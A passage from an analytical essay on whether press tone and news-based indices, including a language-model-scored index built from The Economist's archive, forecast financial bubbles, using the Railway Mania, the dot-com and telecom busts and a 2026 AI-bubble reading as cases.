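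They suggest that shareholders had previously lived near the companies they owned and knew the directors. The railways brought in thousands of distant shareholders who depended on newspapers and would accept a lower return from a company they could read about. The result could also mean that attention had made some shares too expensive to begin with. In either case, a link between news and prices found in one period may not hold in another with different investors. They also found that companies that advertised in *The Times* were over 7% more likely to appear in its articles the following year. The companies may not have bought this coverage, since the newspaper attacked the railways in 1845 while earning a great deal from their advertisements.

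### The network, the mergers and the losses

Britain had 2,441 miles of railway in 1845 and 7,336 in 1852. Parliament approved about 9,800 miles between 1844 and 1848, and companies built a little over half of that. Annual revenue rose from £6 million to £15 million over the same seven years, but share prices at the height of the boom had implied something like £60 million. The optimists were right about the technology but badly overestimated how fast the network would grow. They had hoped for 20,000 miles or more by about 1850, and Britain reached its peak of some 24,000 miles in the early 1920s.

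Mergers had begun during the boom. George Hudson, a promoter known as the Railway King, controlled a third of the railway system by 1845, and companies agreed 20 more mergers in 1846, according to The Peel Web, a history site. After the Mania, 15 companies held 61% of railway capital and took 75% of traffic revenue. By 1870 the top 15 held 80% of the capital, according to the history blog post *railways construction* (2008). Some mergers combined weak companies. The East Anglian Railway, formed from three small lines in 1847, had cost £18,342 a mile by the end of 1848, against a forecast of £8,786. It became part of the larger Great Eastern in 1862.

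Investors' losses depended on what they owned. Established companies had bought or leased other lines at high prices, and had borrowed at high rates to do it. Shareholders in the companies they took over nearly always did well, as did holders of bonds and of preference shares, which receive dividends before ordinary shares. The buyers' ordinary shareholders bore the cost. Charlotte Brontë and her sisters had put most of a small inheritance into one of Hudson's companies, the York & North Midland. Its £50 shares had once traded at £120, but they were worth £20 by the end of 1849, after Hudson's accounting frauds were exposed.

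## The dot-com and telecom busts

In the late 1990s investors funded two kinds of business that depended on the growth of the internet. Dot-com companies, such as online shops, raised money from venture capitalists and then by selling shares to the public. Telecom companies sold shares too, but they also borrowed heavily and spent the money on fibre-optic networks. Both groups' shares collapsed after the Nasdaq index peaked on March 10, 2000. Outside funding for startups shrank by more than half in 2001, but the most complete figures show that telecom companies cut construction sharply only in 2002. *What investment patterns across equipment and industries tell us*, a study of capital spending in those years, found that investment in computers and software slowed in 2000, while communications companies' investment surged that year, probably because they expected far too much profit.

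### Good news on the way up, bad news on the way down

The largest study of dot-com news is *The Role of the Media in the Internet IPO Bubble*, by Bhattacharya, Galpin and colleagues (2009). The researchers matched 458 internet companies that had held an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, with 458 companies from other industries that had also held one. They read all 171,488 news items about these companies from 1996 to 2000 and classed each as good, neutral or bad.

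The press was more positive about internet companies than about other companies while internet shares were soaring, and more negative about them while those shares were collapsing. A tone index built from this coverage would have turned with share prices, not ahead of them, even though it would have looked convincing on a graph.

Between January 1, 1997 and March 24, 2000, the internet shares returned 1,646 percentage points more than the other shares. Bhattacharya and colleagues calculate that media coverage can explain only 2.9% of this gap, or about 48 points. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that the number of good news items minus the number of bad ones helped forecast returns, after controlling for past returns. But the effect was weaker for internet companies, especially during the boom, so investors seem to have partly discounted the hype. That fits Tetlock's finding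 that news tone had a small, short-lived effect on the Dow.

If enthusiastic coverage of the "new economy" made people keener on shares of every kind, it would have raised prices in both groups, and the comparison between them would miss the effect. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that the press created the dot-com boom, and it gives no reason to think that a drop in tone would have signalled its end.

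### The warnings of 1996 to 2000

Investors could read plenty of warnings. The table lists four prominent ones, with the approximate level of the Nasdaq when each appeared. The index peaked at about 5,050.

| Warning | Nasdaq | Time to the peak | Rise by the peak | First fall below that level after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenspan's "irrational exuberance" speech, December 1996 | 1,300 | 39 months | 290% | July 2002 |
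| *The Economist*, "America's bubble economy", April 1998 | 1,870 | 23 months | 170% | March 2001 |
| *Barron's*, "Amazon.bomb", May 1999 | 2,470 | 9 months | 100% | December 2000 |
| *Barron's*, "Burning Up", March 20, 2000 | 4,800 | 10 days after it | None | March 2000 |

Someone who sold technology shares after Greenspan's speech in December 1996 could have bought them back slightly cheaper in April 1997, when the Nasdaq dipped to about 1,200. Someone who sold on the advice of *The Economist* in April 1998 had a better chance that October, when the index fell to about 1,420. Both dips were brief. After recovering, the index did not fall back to its December 1996 level until July 2002, or to its April 1998 level until March 2001. Both warnings were eventually right, since the Nasdaq bottomed out in October 2002 at about 1,110, below its level at the time of either warning. But if a warning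 counts only when it comes within the two years before the peak, Greenspan's was a false alarm and the magazine's was only just a hit.

Few professional investors could stay out of booming shares for years until prices fell. *How the Internet Bubble Broke Records, Rules, Bank Accounts* (Ip, Pulliam and colleagues, 2000), a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes Jay Tracey, a fund manager who twice sold many internet shares in 1999 because he expected a huge fall. He was wrong both times. A few weeks after the second sale, he bought into the IPO of FreeMarkets, an online auctioneer with sales of $16 million and a valuation of $1.8 billion. His fund gained 105.8% that year. Savers choose funds partly by last year's returns, so a manager who acts on a warning a year early may have lost their clients by the time prices fall.

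The same person often expressed both doubt and enthusiasm. Henry Blodget, the best-known internet analyst, regularly predicted that at least 75% of internet companies would fail, yet by July 2000 he gave his highest rating to 12 of the 27 shares he followed. Every IPO prospectus listed the risks at length. A count of sceptical phrases would probably have been high for most of the boom, so it would have been nearly useless for telling one year from another.

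"Burning Up," a *Barron's* article, used company accounts to estimate when each of 207 internet companies would run out of cash, and found that 51 would do so within a year. It appeared just after share prices peaked, but almost a year before the worst quarter for startup funding. A news count would have recorded it only as another negative article about the internet.

### How a growth rate became common knowledge

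The telecom boom rested on a claim about how fast internet traffic was growing. *The Emerging Digital Economy*, published by the US Department of Commerce in April 1998, stated that "Traffic on the Internet has been doubling every 100 days." At that rate, traffic would grow about 12.5-fold in a year (2^(365/100) ≈ 12.5), and demand would exceed almost any capacity that a company that owned fibre could build.

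The claim had briefly been true. According to Coffman and Odlyzko, in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, traffic grew about 100-fold over 1995 and 1996 together. By 1997 growth had slowed, and traffic was doubling roughly once a year.

Later in its report, the Commerce Department credited the number to UUNET, a large internet carrier owned by the telecom company WorldCom. In a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) traced the reference to a white paper by Inktomi, an internet software company. Inktomi had attributed the claim to Mike O'Dell, UUNET's chief scientist. UUNET sold capacity in the market O'Dell was describing.

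The next day, the Associated Press reported that traffic was doubling every 100 days, "the government said". Readers could not tell from the story that the estimate came from UUNET. A month later, *Internet Info for Real People* (1998), a column in the Connecticut local paper The Newtown Bee, remarked that quotations from the report had "ricocheted through mass media", and that the line about 100 days was the one that stuck. A news archive would hold many articles making the claim, all of which traced back to one source.

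The claim's meaning may also have changed as people repeated it. In another message to the list, Odlyzko explained that between 1997 and 2001 O'Dell and John Sidgmore, who ran WorldCom's internet business, had mostly been talking about the capacity of UUNET's own network, not traffic on the whole internet. Capacity can grow much faster than traffic because a company can install equipment before anybody uses it. At the end of 2000, O'Dell wrote that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold. Others at UUNET were less careful. Kevin Boyne, its chief operating officer, said in September 2000 that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years.

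By then the story had respectable supporters outside the company. *Internet growth*, by Odlyzko, quotes Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US telecom regulator, who wrote that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999. James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, cited a similar rate to financial analysts while discussing third-quarter results for 2000. He offered it as proof that the US fibre supply could not meet demand within the next few years.

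### What the measurements showed

Carriers kept their traffic figures secret, so Coffman and Odlyzko had to estimate US internet traffic. As a rough check, they started with households. About 20 million had internet accounts, used them for about 25 hours a month, and received about 5,000 bits a second while connected. That makes roughly 1,000 terabytes a month, and offices probably added at least as much again. They then looked at the public exchange points where carriers hand traffic to one another, some of which published statistics. These points carried about 1,200 terabytes a month at the end of 1997. Coffman and Odlyzko assumed that 30% of all traffic passed through them, which put the US total at about 4,000 terabytes a month, compared with 1,800 in mid-1996.

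Traffic had therefore slightly more than doubled in a year and a half. If it had doubled every 100 days, it would have grown about 45-fold. The 30% share is a guess, but no plausible error in it could explain so large a difference.

Coffman and Odlyzko also found a contradiction that any reader of the business press could have noticed. In an interview early in 1998, Sidgmore said that WorldCom's internet revenue was about doubling each year, and later that the bandwidth of UUNET's links was growing tenfold. UUNET had not cut its prices by anything close to a factor of five, so both statements could be true only if something unusual was going on.

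They published these estimates in October 1998, about 17 months before the share price peak. Odlyzko later calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, as the popular story held, it would have grown by a factor of almost 17 million. Even with 500 million users worldwide, each would have needed to receive about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most people at the time had modems that received at most 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

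Odlyzko worked for AT&T, a competitor of WorldCom, and admitted that much of his evidence was circumstantial. But other estimates were also far below the 700% to 1,500% a year that a doubling every three or four months implies. A joint study by J.P. Morgan and McKinsey, based partly on his work, put annual growth at close to 100%, and the consulting firm RHK estimated 200%.

A second mistake made the first one worse. In 1997 the public internet accounted for only about a tenth of the capacity on US long-distance networks. Telephone calls and private company networks made up the rest, and they were growing much more slowly. Using the shares and growth rates from Odlyzko, in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, one can work out what four more years would bring:

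| Traffic | Size at end of 1997 | Annual growth | Size at end of 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Private company networks | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Public internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

Total demand should have grown about fourfold, and Odlyzko reports that it did. Over the same four years, telecom companies increased the length of fibre in their US long-distance networks fivefold, and better equipment could send about 100 times as much data down each strand, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. Anyone who believed that all traffic was doubling every 100 days would have expected demand to grow about 25,000-fold and thought this expansion too small.

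### Why a tone index could not have caught it

The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days was roughly true in 1996 and badly wrong in 1999. A tone index would have scored it as neutral or good news in both years because the wording was the same. Detecting the error required comparing the claim with traffic data, which no method of scoring words does. A language model used only to judge tone would also miss the error, since it would correctly classify the claim as optimistic.

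Tone can still be informative if enough people know that a story is false and journalists quote them. In this case, many people knew but kept quiet. Odlyzko's *Summary on Internet traffic growth myths* (2010) collects network engineers' recollections. Those who had worked at large carriers since the early 1990s were sure by the end of the decade that the claim was false, because they could see the traffic UUNET exchanged with their networks. Newer engineers at small companies, whose own traffic was sometimes growing very rapidly, tended to take the claim seriously.

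Some of the experienced engineers did not say so in public because they did not want to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders. Others found the story useful when they asked their bosses for equipment. Genuity, another large carrier, decided at a high level not to speak out, because if everyone believed that the internet was growing tenfold a year, a company that reported doubling would look as though it was losing customers. Even AT&T's internet division told customers that traffic grew tenfold each year, until Odlyzko met its managers at the end of 2000 and persuaded them otherwise. These recollections were gathered ten years later and may flatter the people who supplied them, but Coffman and Odlyzko's 1998 paper shows that the correct figure was available.

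A news index gives more weight to claims that journalists print often. During the telecom boom, they often printed UUNET's figure and rarely the correct one, so averaging over more newspapers would have made the index steadier but no more accurate. Lardner's survey of railway costs had the same problem in 1846.

Odlyzko's *Bubbles, gullibility, and other challenges for economics, psychology, sociology, and information sciences* (2010) argues that it should be possible to measure gullibility objectively, which would provide a different kind of indicator. He points out that the authorities who might be expected to restrain a bubble have often promoted it. One possible measure of gullibility is how often newspapers repeat a growth claim that simple arithmetic rules out. This might have worked for the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, but someone would first have to do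 the arithmetic, and an investor who had done it would have little need for the count.

### When funding and construction fell

The table shows US spending in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The telecom figures cover telephone, mobile and cable companies and come from *Broadband Investment Continues Trending Down in 2016* (Brogan, 2017), a brief by the industry association USTelecom.

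| Year | Telecom capex | Venture investment |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 72.1 | 21.6 |
| 1999 | 91.8 | about 55 |
| 2000 | 118.1 | about 105 |
| 2001 | 111.5 | 41.3 |
| 2002 | 72.0 | 21.2 |
| 2003 | 57.0 | 18.2 |

Most of the venture figures come from the survey by PricewaterhouseCoopers and the National Venture Capital Association. The 2000 total comes from Smart Data Collective, which used the same survey's data, and the 2003 total comes from PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication. The 1999 figure is an estimate based on a narrower survey. Ip and colleagues quote that survey as showing that investment rose from $14.3 billion in 1998 to $36.5 billion in 1999. Applying the same growth rate to the 1998 figure of $21.6 billion gives about $55 billion.

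Venture investment peaked in the first quarter of 2000, the same quarter as the Nasdaq, and then fell in each of the next four quarters, according to SSTI, a US non-profit that follows technology policy. The steepest drop came in the first quarter of 2001, when venture capitalists invested $10.1 billion, 40% less than in the quarter before. The total for 2001 was 61% below that for 2000, well beyond the one-third fall suggested earlier as the test of a funding reversal. Funding had not recovered 15 years later. The $58.8 billion invested in 2015 was the second-highest total since 1995, according to NVCA's *$11.3 Billion in Venture Capital Deployed to Startup Ecosystem in Fourth Quarter*, but little more than half the figure for 2000.

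Venture capitalists probably stopped funding startups because they could no longer sell them, not because they had run out of money. *Industry, Technology, and the Global Marketplace*, a chapter of a National Science Foundation report, shows that investors promised venture funds a record $105.8 billion in 2000. The funds had made their profits by taking companies public, sometimes within months. Mothernature.com, an online health shop, received its first venture money in June 1998 and went public in December 1999. When the public stopped buying such shares, venture capitalists had much less reason to finance the next company. That is why startup funding fell so quickly, and it suggests that share prices are a better early sign for this kind of funding than newspaper coverage.

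Telecom capex took longer to fall. It dropped 6% in 2001, 35% in 2002 and 21% in 2003, which left it 52% below its peak and almost back at its 1996 level. The first year in which spending was at least 20% below its peak was 2002, which began nearly 22 months after March 2000. The equivalent lag for the railways was about two and a half years.

The lag depends on whose figures one uses. *Surviving the crunch in capital expenditures* (2002), an article in the optical-industry magazine Lightwave, gives RHK's estimates of telephone carriers' capex as $97 billion in 2000, $77 billion in 2001, and an expected $46 billion to $51 billion in 2002. By these estimates, capex had already fallen 21% in 2001, so the same rule would date the reversal a year earlier. When tracking AI capex, it would therefore help to choose in advance which total to use.

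Melanie Swan of RHK told the magazine that telecom companies could see business slowing in 2000 but had already signed two- to three-year contracts to complete their networks. Some companies' accounts showed the danger. Telephone companies normally spend about 20% of their revenue on capex. In 1999 and 2000 some spent 30–40%, and Level 3 spent 400%, so lenders and shareholders had to supply nearly all of the money. A ratio like that identifies the companies that will have to stop building when outside funding ends, but it doesn't show when a collapse will come.

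The failures followed in roughly that order, with the newer and more indebted companies first:

- NorthPoint, which sold broadband lines, filed for bankruptcy in January 2001, ten months after the Nasdaq's peak.
- Winstar, a wireless carrier, filed in April 2001.
- 360networks, a fibre builder, filed in June 2001.
- Exodus, which ran data centres for internet companies, filed in September 2001.
- Global Crossing, owner of a worldwide fibre network, filed in January 2002.
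- WorldCom filed in July 2002, 28 months after the peak, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in US history. It had just admitted to a huge accounting fraud, so its collapse was not simply a result of overbuilding.

### Before, with or after

Set against the share price peak of March 2000, the different series turned in this order:

| Series | When it turned | Relation to share prices |
|---|---|---|
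| Tone of news about internet companies | As shares fell in 2000 | At about the same time |
| Venture investment | After the first quarter of 2000 | In the same quarter |
| The traffic-doubling story | Still in use in late 2000 | At least six months later |
| Telecom capex | A small fall in 2001, a large one in 2002 | One to two years later |

The tone of news coverage gave no useful advance warning of the falls in share prices and venture funding. On this evidence, the volume of coverage was no more useful. The press wrote more about internet companies than about other new listings, but article counts would have shown that they were fashionable in 1997 as well as in 2000, not when the reversal would come.

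A news index had a better chance of forecasting the fall in capex. Articles about internet companies turned gloomy in 2000, so an index of their tone could have given a year or more of notice before telecom construction fell sharply, though the Nasdaq gave at least as much. An index limited to stories about demand for telecom capacity might have stayed positive until the end of 2000, because executives were still quoting the false growth rate.

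The dot-com and telecom busts were too closely linked to count as two independent tests of whether news counts and sentiment indices forecast reversals. The same investors lost confidence in both industries within a few months, and many dot-coms had been customers of the telecom companies. The two busts are perhaps equivalent to one and a half independent cases, and there are very few others.

### Mergers and idle fibre

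Telecom equipment makers lost $1 trillion of market value in the year to March 2001, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank. Telecom service companies cut nearly 193,000 jobs between January 2000 and November 2003. Spending on network equipment and construction recovered slowly. USTelecom put it at $102.4 billion for 2022 and $89.6 billion for 2024, both below the figure for 2000 even before adjusting for inflation.

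The surviving companies merged. In 2002 Lightwave listed seven carriers that were expected to account for close to 90% of spending on US wired networks: Verizon, SBC, BellSouth, Qwest, AT&T, WorldCom and Sprint. By the end of 2006 only four remained. SBC bought AT&T, took its name and then bought BellSouth, while Verizon bought what was left of WorldCom. Buyers with cash bought networks for a small fraction of what they had cost. A Singaporean company paid $250 million for control of Global Crossing, which had once had a market value of more than $40 billion. Level 3 survived its own debts, bought Global Crossing in 2011, and in 2017 became part of the company now called Lumen.

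The fibre stayed in the ground, most of it unused. In a talk in December 2002, Odlyzko calculated that one strand with the best equipment could carry 800 billion bits a second. Traffic on the entire US internet backbone averaged about 300 billion, so in principle it would have used less than half the capacity of one strand. He advised his audience to think of long-distance fibre as a free resource from then on. The glut of electronic equipment was smaller, but that equipment was becoming obsolete, while fibre lasts for decades and carries more data each time engineers improve the devices at its ends.

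Capacity had outgrown demand by a factor of about 125 between 1997 and 2001. If traffic doubled every year, it would take about seven years to catch up. In the meantime, long-distance transmission added little to the cost of a home broadband connection, about $3 a month per user by Odlyzko's estimate. He expected people to use the capacity to download files and streaming to remain unimportant. He was wrong about streaming. YouTube opened in 2005 and Netflix began streaming films in 2007, and both could grow as fast as they did partly because the telecom companies' shareholders and lenders had already paid for much of the network.

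## Indices built to detect bubbles from the press

Most of the researchers discussed so far measured the tone or volume of news and then checked whether it was related to reversals, but a few have built indices specifically to detect bubbles. An early attempt, *Mining the Web for the Voice of the Herd* (2012), found that the language of finance articles shifted along with the stock market. It also gives a good reason to study words even though prices are easier to get. During a boom, people ignore warnings based on prices because a popular story explains why the old ways of valuing shares no longer apply. In the late 1990s the story was the "new economy", and before the 2007 crash it was low interest rates.

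Grotteria, Monteiro and Yannelis built the most ambitious index of this kind from *The Economist*. In November 2026, news outlets around the world reported the index's reading of 97% for AI shares.

### From 796,000 articles to one percentage

The researchers built the index in four steps:

1. They gave a language model about 796,000 articles published between 1843 and 2013. The model flagged about 468,000 of them, or 59%, as "containing substantive discussions of financial markets", as Wilkins reports.
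2. The model scored each of these articles on several measures, including how strongly it told a speculative story. CFi.CN's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026), an item on a Chinese financial news site, lists language about excessive speculation, worries about valuation, warnings from regulators and investor mania.
3. The researchers compared the scores with 22 known bubbles in ten countries. Techkoll names the Railway Mania, the dot-com bubble and the housing boom before the 2008 financial crisis among them.
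4. They entered the scores into three statistical models, which weight them differently. Each model estimates the probability that a bubble is under way at a given date.

The first step leaves an average of about 230 articles a month, so a few odd ones shouldn't move the index much. But the articles all come from one magazine, so their opinions are far from independent. James Wilson wrote most of *The Economist* in the 1840s, and the index for those years largely reflects his views.

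Step three depends on when each bubble began. One of the price tests described earlier dates the start of exuberance in the Nasdaq to 1995, while another detects it only from December 1999. A high reading in 1996 would be a correct warning by the first date and a false alarm by the second. The list of known bubbles also depends on hindsight, because historians seldom call a boom a bubble unless it ended badly. They often learn about old booms from *The Economist* itself, so some of the agreement between the magazine and the list may be circular.

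The choice of model in step four strongly affects the result. The 97% comes from a dynamic factor model, according to *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Such a model assumes that one hidden quantity, which changes over time, drives all the scores. That quantity rises when language about speculation, valuation and mania intensifies at the same time, but if only one score rises, the model treats most of the change as noise. This makes the model suited to detecting a bubble, but the scores would also rise together if the magazine adopted a more excitable style.

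The other two models gave a probability of about 40%. In odds, 97% is about 32 to 1 in favour of a bubble and 40% is 2 to 3, so the odds differ by a factor of almost 50. The average of the three estimates is 59%. Sputnik describes the 97% as the most pessimistic of them, although most headlines quoted it alone.

The archive ends in 2013, so the researchers had to extend the index by almost 13 years to reach September 2026. If they fixed the weights using the older articles, the AI boom can't have influenced them, which is an advantage. But changes in the magazine's length, style or mix of subjects since 2013 could shift the reading even if the danger stayed the same. The years since 2013 would make a valuable test because commentators called many markets bubbles then. If the index was often above 90% in those years, its 2026 reading would deserve little attention.

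### Crying wolf

The researchers also estimated how likely a major market collapse within six months would seem to someone who relied on the articles. The average was about 20%, while CFi.CN gives the actual frequency as 5.7%. A 20% chance every six months would mean a collapse about once every two and a half years, but the actual rate was about one every nine years.

The researchers call this exaggeration "crying wolf". According to the *Financial Times* column that Roush quotes, the implied probability never fell below 12%, and at least one article warned of a bubble in every month of the 170 years. The presence of warnings in the press is therefore worthless as a signal on its own. Grotteria argues that the useful question is whether journalists are "warning louder than usual".

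A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 5.7% is odds of about 1 to 16.5, so the articles overstate the odds of a collapse by a factor of about four. If they always overstate the odds by this factor, then when they imply a 40% chance, the corrected probability is about 14%. That is well over twice the usual risk, but it still leaves an 86% chance of no collapse in the next six months.

Some of the exaggeration may come from the language model rather than the journalists. Few articles state the probability of a crash, so the model presumably had to infer one. When an article gives no clear indication of what will happen, the model may well default to something like 10% or 15%, and the floor of 12% looks like such a default. Human readers could check this by estimating the probability for a sample of the same articles.

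The Evidence-Based Investor, an investing website, claims nearly the opposite, that the financial press doesn't warn investors about bubbles. The two claims may be compatible, because a model built to detect hints of danger will find them in almost any article about markets, but reporters write plainly that shares are in a bubble far less often. *The Economist*'s writers also comment on whole economies and may be more willing to call a market overpriced than reporters who cover single companies.

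### Hits, misses and false alarms

By the researchers' account, the index picks out many past bubbles, among them the housing boom that preceded the 2008 crash, the Savings and Loan crisis and the dot-com boom. The Savings and Loan crisis was a wave of failures among US mortgage lenders in the 1980s, not a reversal in share prices like that of 2000, so identifying it counts as a success for the index only under a broad definition of a bubble.

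Wilkins reports that the index stood at 94% before the dot-com crash, and Sputnik reports 92% at the bubble's peak in 2000. Either figure shows that the index detected the bubble, but this is expected because the bubble was on the list the researchers used for comparison.

The best summary of the index's overall record is a figure of 74%, which press reports describe in two ways. CFi.CN presents it as the share of bubble periods the index detected, which would mean it missed about one in four. Techkoll describes it as a share of comparisons, which is probably correct because it matches a standard measure of such indices. Each comparison pairs a month from a bubble with one from a normal period, and the index is right if it was higher in the bubble month. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time and a perfect index 100%.

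If 74% is a score of this kind, it is possible to estimate what a warning from the index is worth. The table assumes that readings follow bell curves of equal width in bubble months and normal months:

| Normal months wrongly flagged | Bubble months correctly flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 4.6 |
| 10% | 36% | 3.6 |
| 20% | 53% | 2.6 |

These ratios are respectable but modest, and they are for detecting a bubble, which is easier than forecasting its end. The 97% probability also looks too high given these ratios. If bubbles fill 15% of all months, a reading would have to be about four times as likely in a bubble month as in a normal one to justify a probability of 40%, and about 180 times as likely to justify 97%. The first ratio is within the range of the table, but an index that ranks a bubble month above a normal one only 74% of the time will very seldom provide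 evidence as strong as the second. CFi.CN reports that the index was more accurate during the dot-com bubble, so the dynamic factor model may do better in technology booms, but relying on that result would base the estimate mainly on one episode.

CFi.CN reports that the index reduced the error in forecasts of the Nasdaq's return over the next 12 months by 11%. For example, forecasts that typically missed by 25 percentage points would now miss by about 22. But between the Nasdaq's start in 1971 and 2013, the boom and bust around 2000 was the only one of its size. Better forecasts for those few years could account for much of the improvement.

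Sputnik also reports that a crash followed every time the index rose above 40% to 50%. This is the strongest reason to take the 2026 readings seriously, since even the two lower ones are at the edge of that range. But the claim means little without a time limit for the crash and a count of separate episodes. If a crash had followed each of five rises above that threshold, the true chance of a crash could still be as low as 55%, since a 55% chance would produce five in a row about one time in 20. Someone who chooses the threshold after seeing the whole history can also set it just above the highest reading that no crash followed.

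All these figures rest on at most 22 bubbles, and probably fewer independent ones, because a boom that spreads across borders can appear on the list once for each country. Greenwood and colleagues' 21 industry crashes fell into only about eight periods, and a similar overlap here would leave perhaps ten separate events in 170 years. Most involved railways, banks or housing and reveal little about how a boom in chips and data centres might end.

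### What 97% implies about a crash

None of the study's bubble probabilities measures the chance of an imminent crash, as The Intellectualist (2026), in *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds*, points out. To get from one to the other, a reader has to assume something about how long bubbles last. Suppose that they last three years on average, so that any half-year has a one-in-six chance of being the last, and that without a bubble the chance of a crash in six months is 2%. Then

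chance of a crash within six months = P(bubble) × 1/6 + P(no bubble) × 0.02

A 97% probability of a bubble implies about a 16% chance of a crash within six months, and a 40% probability implies about 8%. The crash risk therefore differs between the models by a factor of two. Both estimates are above the historical 5.7%, but a crash within six months is unlikely under either.

London Business School's article, by Grotteria and Othen, goes well beyond this. Its title is a warning to expect a major market collapse, and its summary includes advice that leaders prepare for one because "we are 97% likely in an AI financial bubble". A 16% risk is too low to justify expecting a crash, though it can justify cheap precautions. Neither the title nor the summary mentions the two estimates of about 40%. One of the study's authors co-wrote the article, so the exaggeration isn't entirely the fault of careless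 reporters.

The timing weakens the claim further. The study reached the press in mid-November, after the sell-off of November 5, so nobody outside the research team could have used the September reading as a warning at the time. The reading therefore does not count as a successful public forecast of the fall in share prices that followed.

Some evidence suggests that when the press talks loudly of a bubble, the crash is still some way off. Klement, in *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon*, describes a study of press coverage of shares that soared and then collapsed. Talk of a bubble in Yahoo shares intensified about a year before they peaked. By the time they crashed, the proportion of articles that treated Yahoo as a bubble was about half its 1997 and 1998 level. Journalists may have grown tired of a warning that kept proving wrong. The press called GameStop, a video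 game retailer whose shares soared in 2021, a bubble immediately and kept doing so until the crash, but the study found that most cases resembled Yahoo.

The press may write less about a single company at the peak than a year earlier. The *Economist* index, by contrast, was still above 90% in 2000. A reader can't know in advance which pattern AI will follow, so neither a rise nor a fall from 97% would clearly signal that a crash was closer.

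### Whether the language model knew the outcomes

Look-ahead bias could make the index seem better at detecting old bubbles than it would have been at the time, especially the famous ones that the researchers cite as successes. A language model trained on accounts of the 2000 crash may classify a routine remark about internet shares from 1999 as a sign of mania, and a similar remark from 2004 as harmless.

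The "crying wolf" result is some evidence that the problem is limited. A model that relied heavily on its memory would have assigned very low probabilities of a collapse to most months, because most were safe. Instead, the implied probabilities averaged more than three times the true frequency. But a little hindsight about a few famous years would be enough to raise the 74% score, and would hardly change the long-run average.

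Hindsight should affect the 2026 reading differently. If the model gave articles from 1999 higher scores because its training data covered the crash, the 2026 reading is if anything too low by comparison, since the model had no such data about what followed. But recent models have also been trained on years of articles that call AI a bubble, which may lead them to give any article about Nvidia a high score. The net effect could go either way. Scoring the archive again with a model trained only on older text, as Goetzmann and colleagues did for crash stories, would show how much of the index's historical record depends on hindsight.

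### Near-perfect forecasts of S&P 500 bubbles

*A Three-Step Machine Learning Approach to Predict Market Bubbles with Financial News* (Atsiwo, 2025) reports far better results from a much smaller project. Atsiwo first dated past bubbles in the S&P 500 by applying a right-tailed test to the ratio of share prices to dividends from 1940 to 2023, which marked 128 months as bubbles. A version of FinBERT then scored each news headline as its probability of being positive minus its probability of being negative. Finally, Atsiwo trained several machine-learning programs to recognise the bubble months from seven inputs: news tone, economic output (GDP), inflation, unemployment, the balance of payments and two interest rates.

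The best program was right 98% of the time. In a test on 303 data points, it found 63 of the 65 that belonged to bubbles and wrongly flagged two of the other 238. If a "hit" means a correctly recognised bubble, its hit rate was 97%, its false alarm rate 0.8% and its likelihood ratio about 115. No other indicator in this field comes close to these figures, but there are good reasons to doubt that the program is this accurate.

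The program used economic data for a given date to classify that same date as a bubble or not, so even a perfect score would give no lead time. Atsiwo's definition of a bubble is also odd because it includes both rapid rises and financial collapses, and the 128 months divide almost equally between the two. The stock market crash at the start of the pandemic counts as a bubble period, for example. A warning could therefore mean that prices are soaring or that they have already crashed, and another part of the program has to determine which.

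The test was probably much too easy. Atsiwo converted monthly and quarterly figures into values for every two weeks by drawing smooth curves between them. Each new value therefore depends on the real figures before and after it, and is almost identical to its neighbours. Atsiwo then used cross-validation, so if one date was in the training data and a neighbouring date was in the test data, the program could reuse the first date's answer for the second.

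The results of the simpler programs suggest that this happened. One of them, k-nearest neighbours, repeats the answer of the three most similar data points without looking for a general rule, and it was right 97% of the time. Logistic regression, which has to fit a single formula to the whole period, was right only 75% of the time. Never predicting a bubble would have worked at least as well, because 79% of the test points were not bubbles. If a broad economic pattern signalled bubbles, logistic regression should have picked up some of it.

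News tone was the least important of the seven inputs in every version of the program, and Atsiwo concludes that it brought only a "marginal improvement". Output, inflation and the balance of payments together accounted for more than 75% of the importance scores. If Atsiwo used the levels of output and prices rather than their growth, both would rise in nearly every year and so roughly indicate the date, which would let the program memorise when past bubbles took place.

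Even that is uncertain, because the news sources changed. The headlines from *The New York Times* go back to 1960, but the more than half a million from Reuters and Bloomberg come from recent years. A shift in tone around 2010 might only reflect the added sources.

### A price curve with a measure of hype

Cao and colleagues started from a model that, unlike the *Economist* index, tries to say when a bubble will end. Physicists developed it by comparing markets before a crash to materials that are about to change state. It describes the price p at time t as

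ln p(t) = A + B(tc − t)^m + C(tc − t)^m × cos(ω ln(tc − t) + φ)

Here tc is the date when the boom should end. If B is negative and m lies between 0 and 1, the price rises faster as that date approaches. For example, if B = −0.1, m = 0.5, time is measured in months and the last term is ignored, the price gains 65% between 100 and 25 months before the end, and another 65% in the final 25 months. The last term adds waves of optimism and doubt that shorten as the end nears.

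Users fit the model to past prices by adjusting seven unknown numbers, one of which is the end date. With so many numbers to adjust, quite different end dates can fit almost equally well, so the precise date is less useful than it looks.

Cao and colleagues added news to this model. They measured how far a stock's price was above or below the fitted curve, and combined that gap with the tone of the stock's news coverage and the Hype Index, which is the stock's share of all financial news. They used the result to label past periods as bubbles or underpricing, and trained a neural network on market data to produce a "Bubble Score". Because press coverage is part of their definition of a bubble, reproducing the labels, however accurately, can't show that heavy coverage comes before a reversal.

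Cao and colleagues also cite a study by Maghyereh and Abdoh in which gloomy economic news made bubbles in gold and platinum more likely, especially during crises. This is plausible because frightened investors often buy gold. The tone associated with a bubble therefore depends on the asset, and an index designed to detect bubbles from optimism would have missed these.

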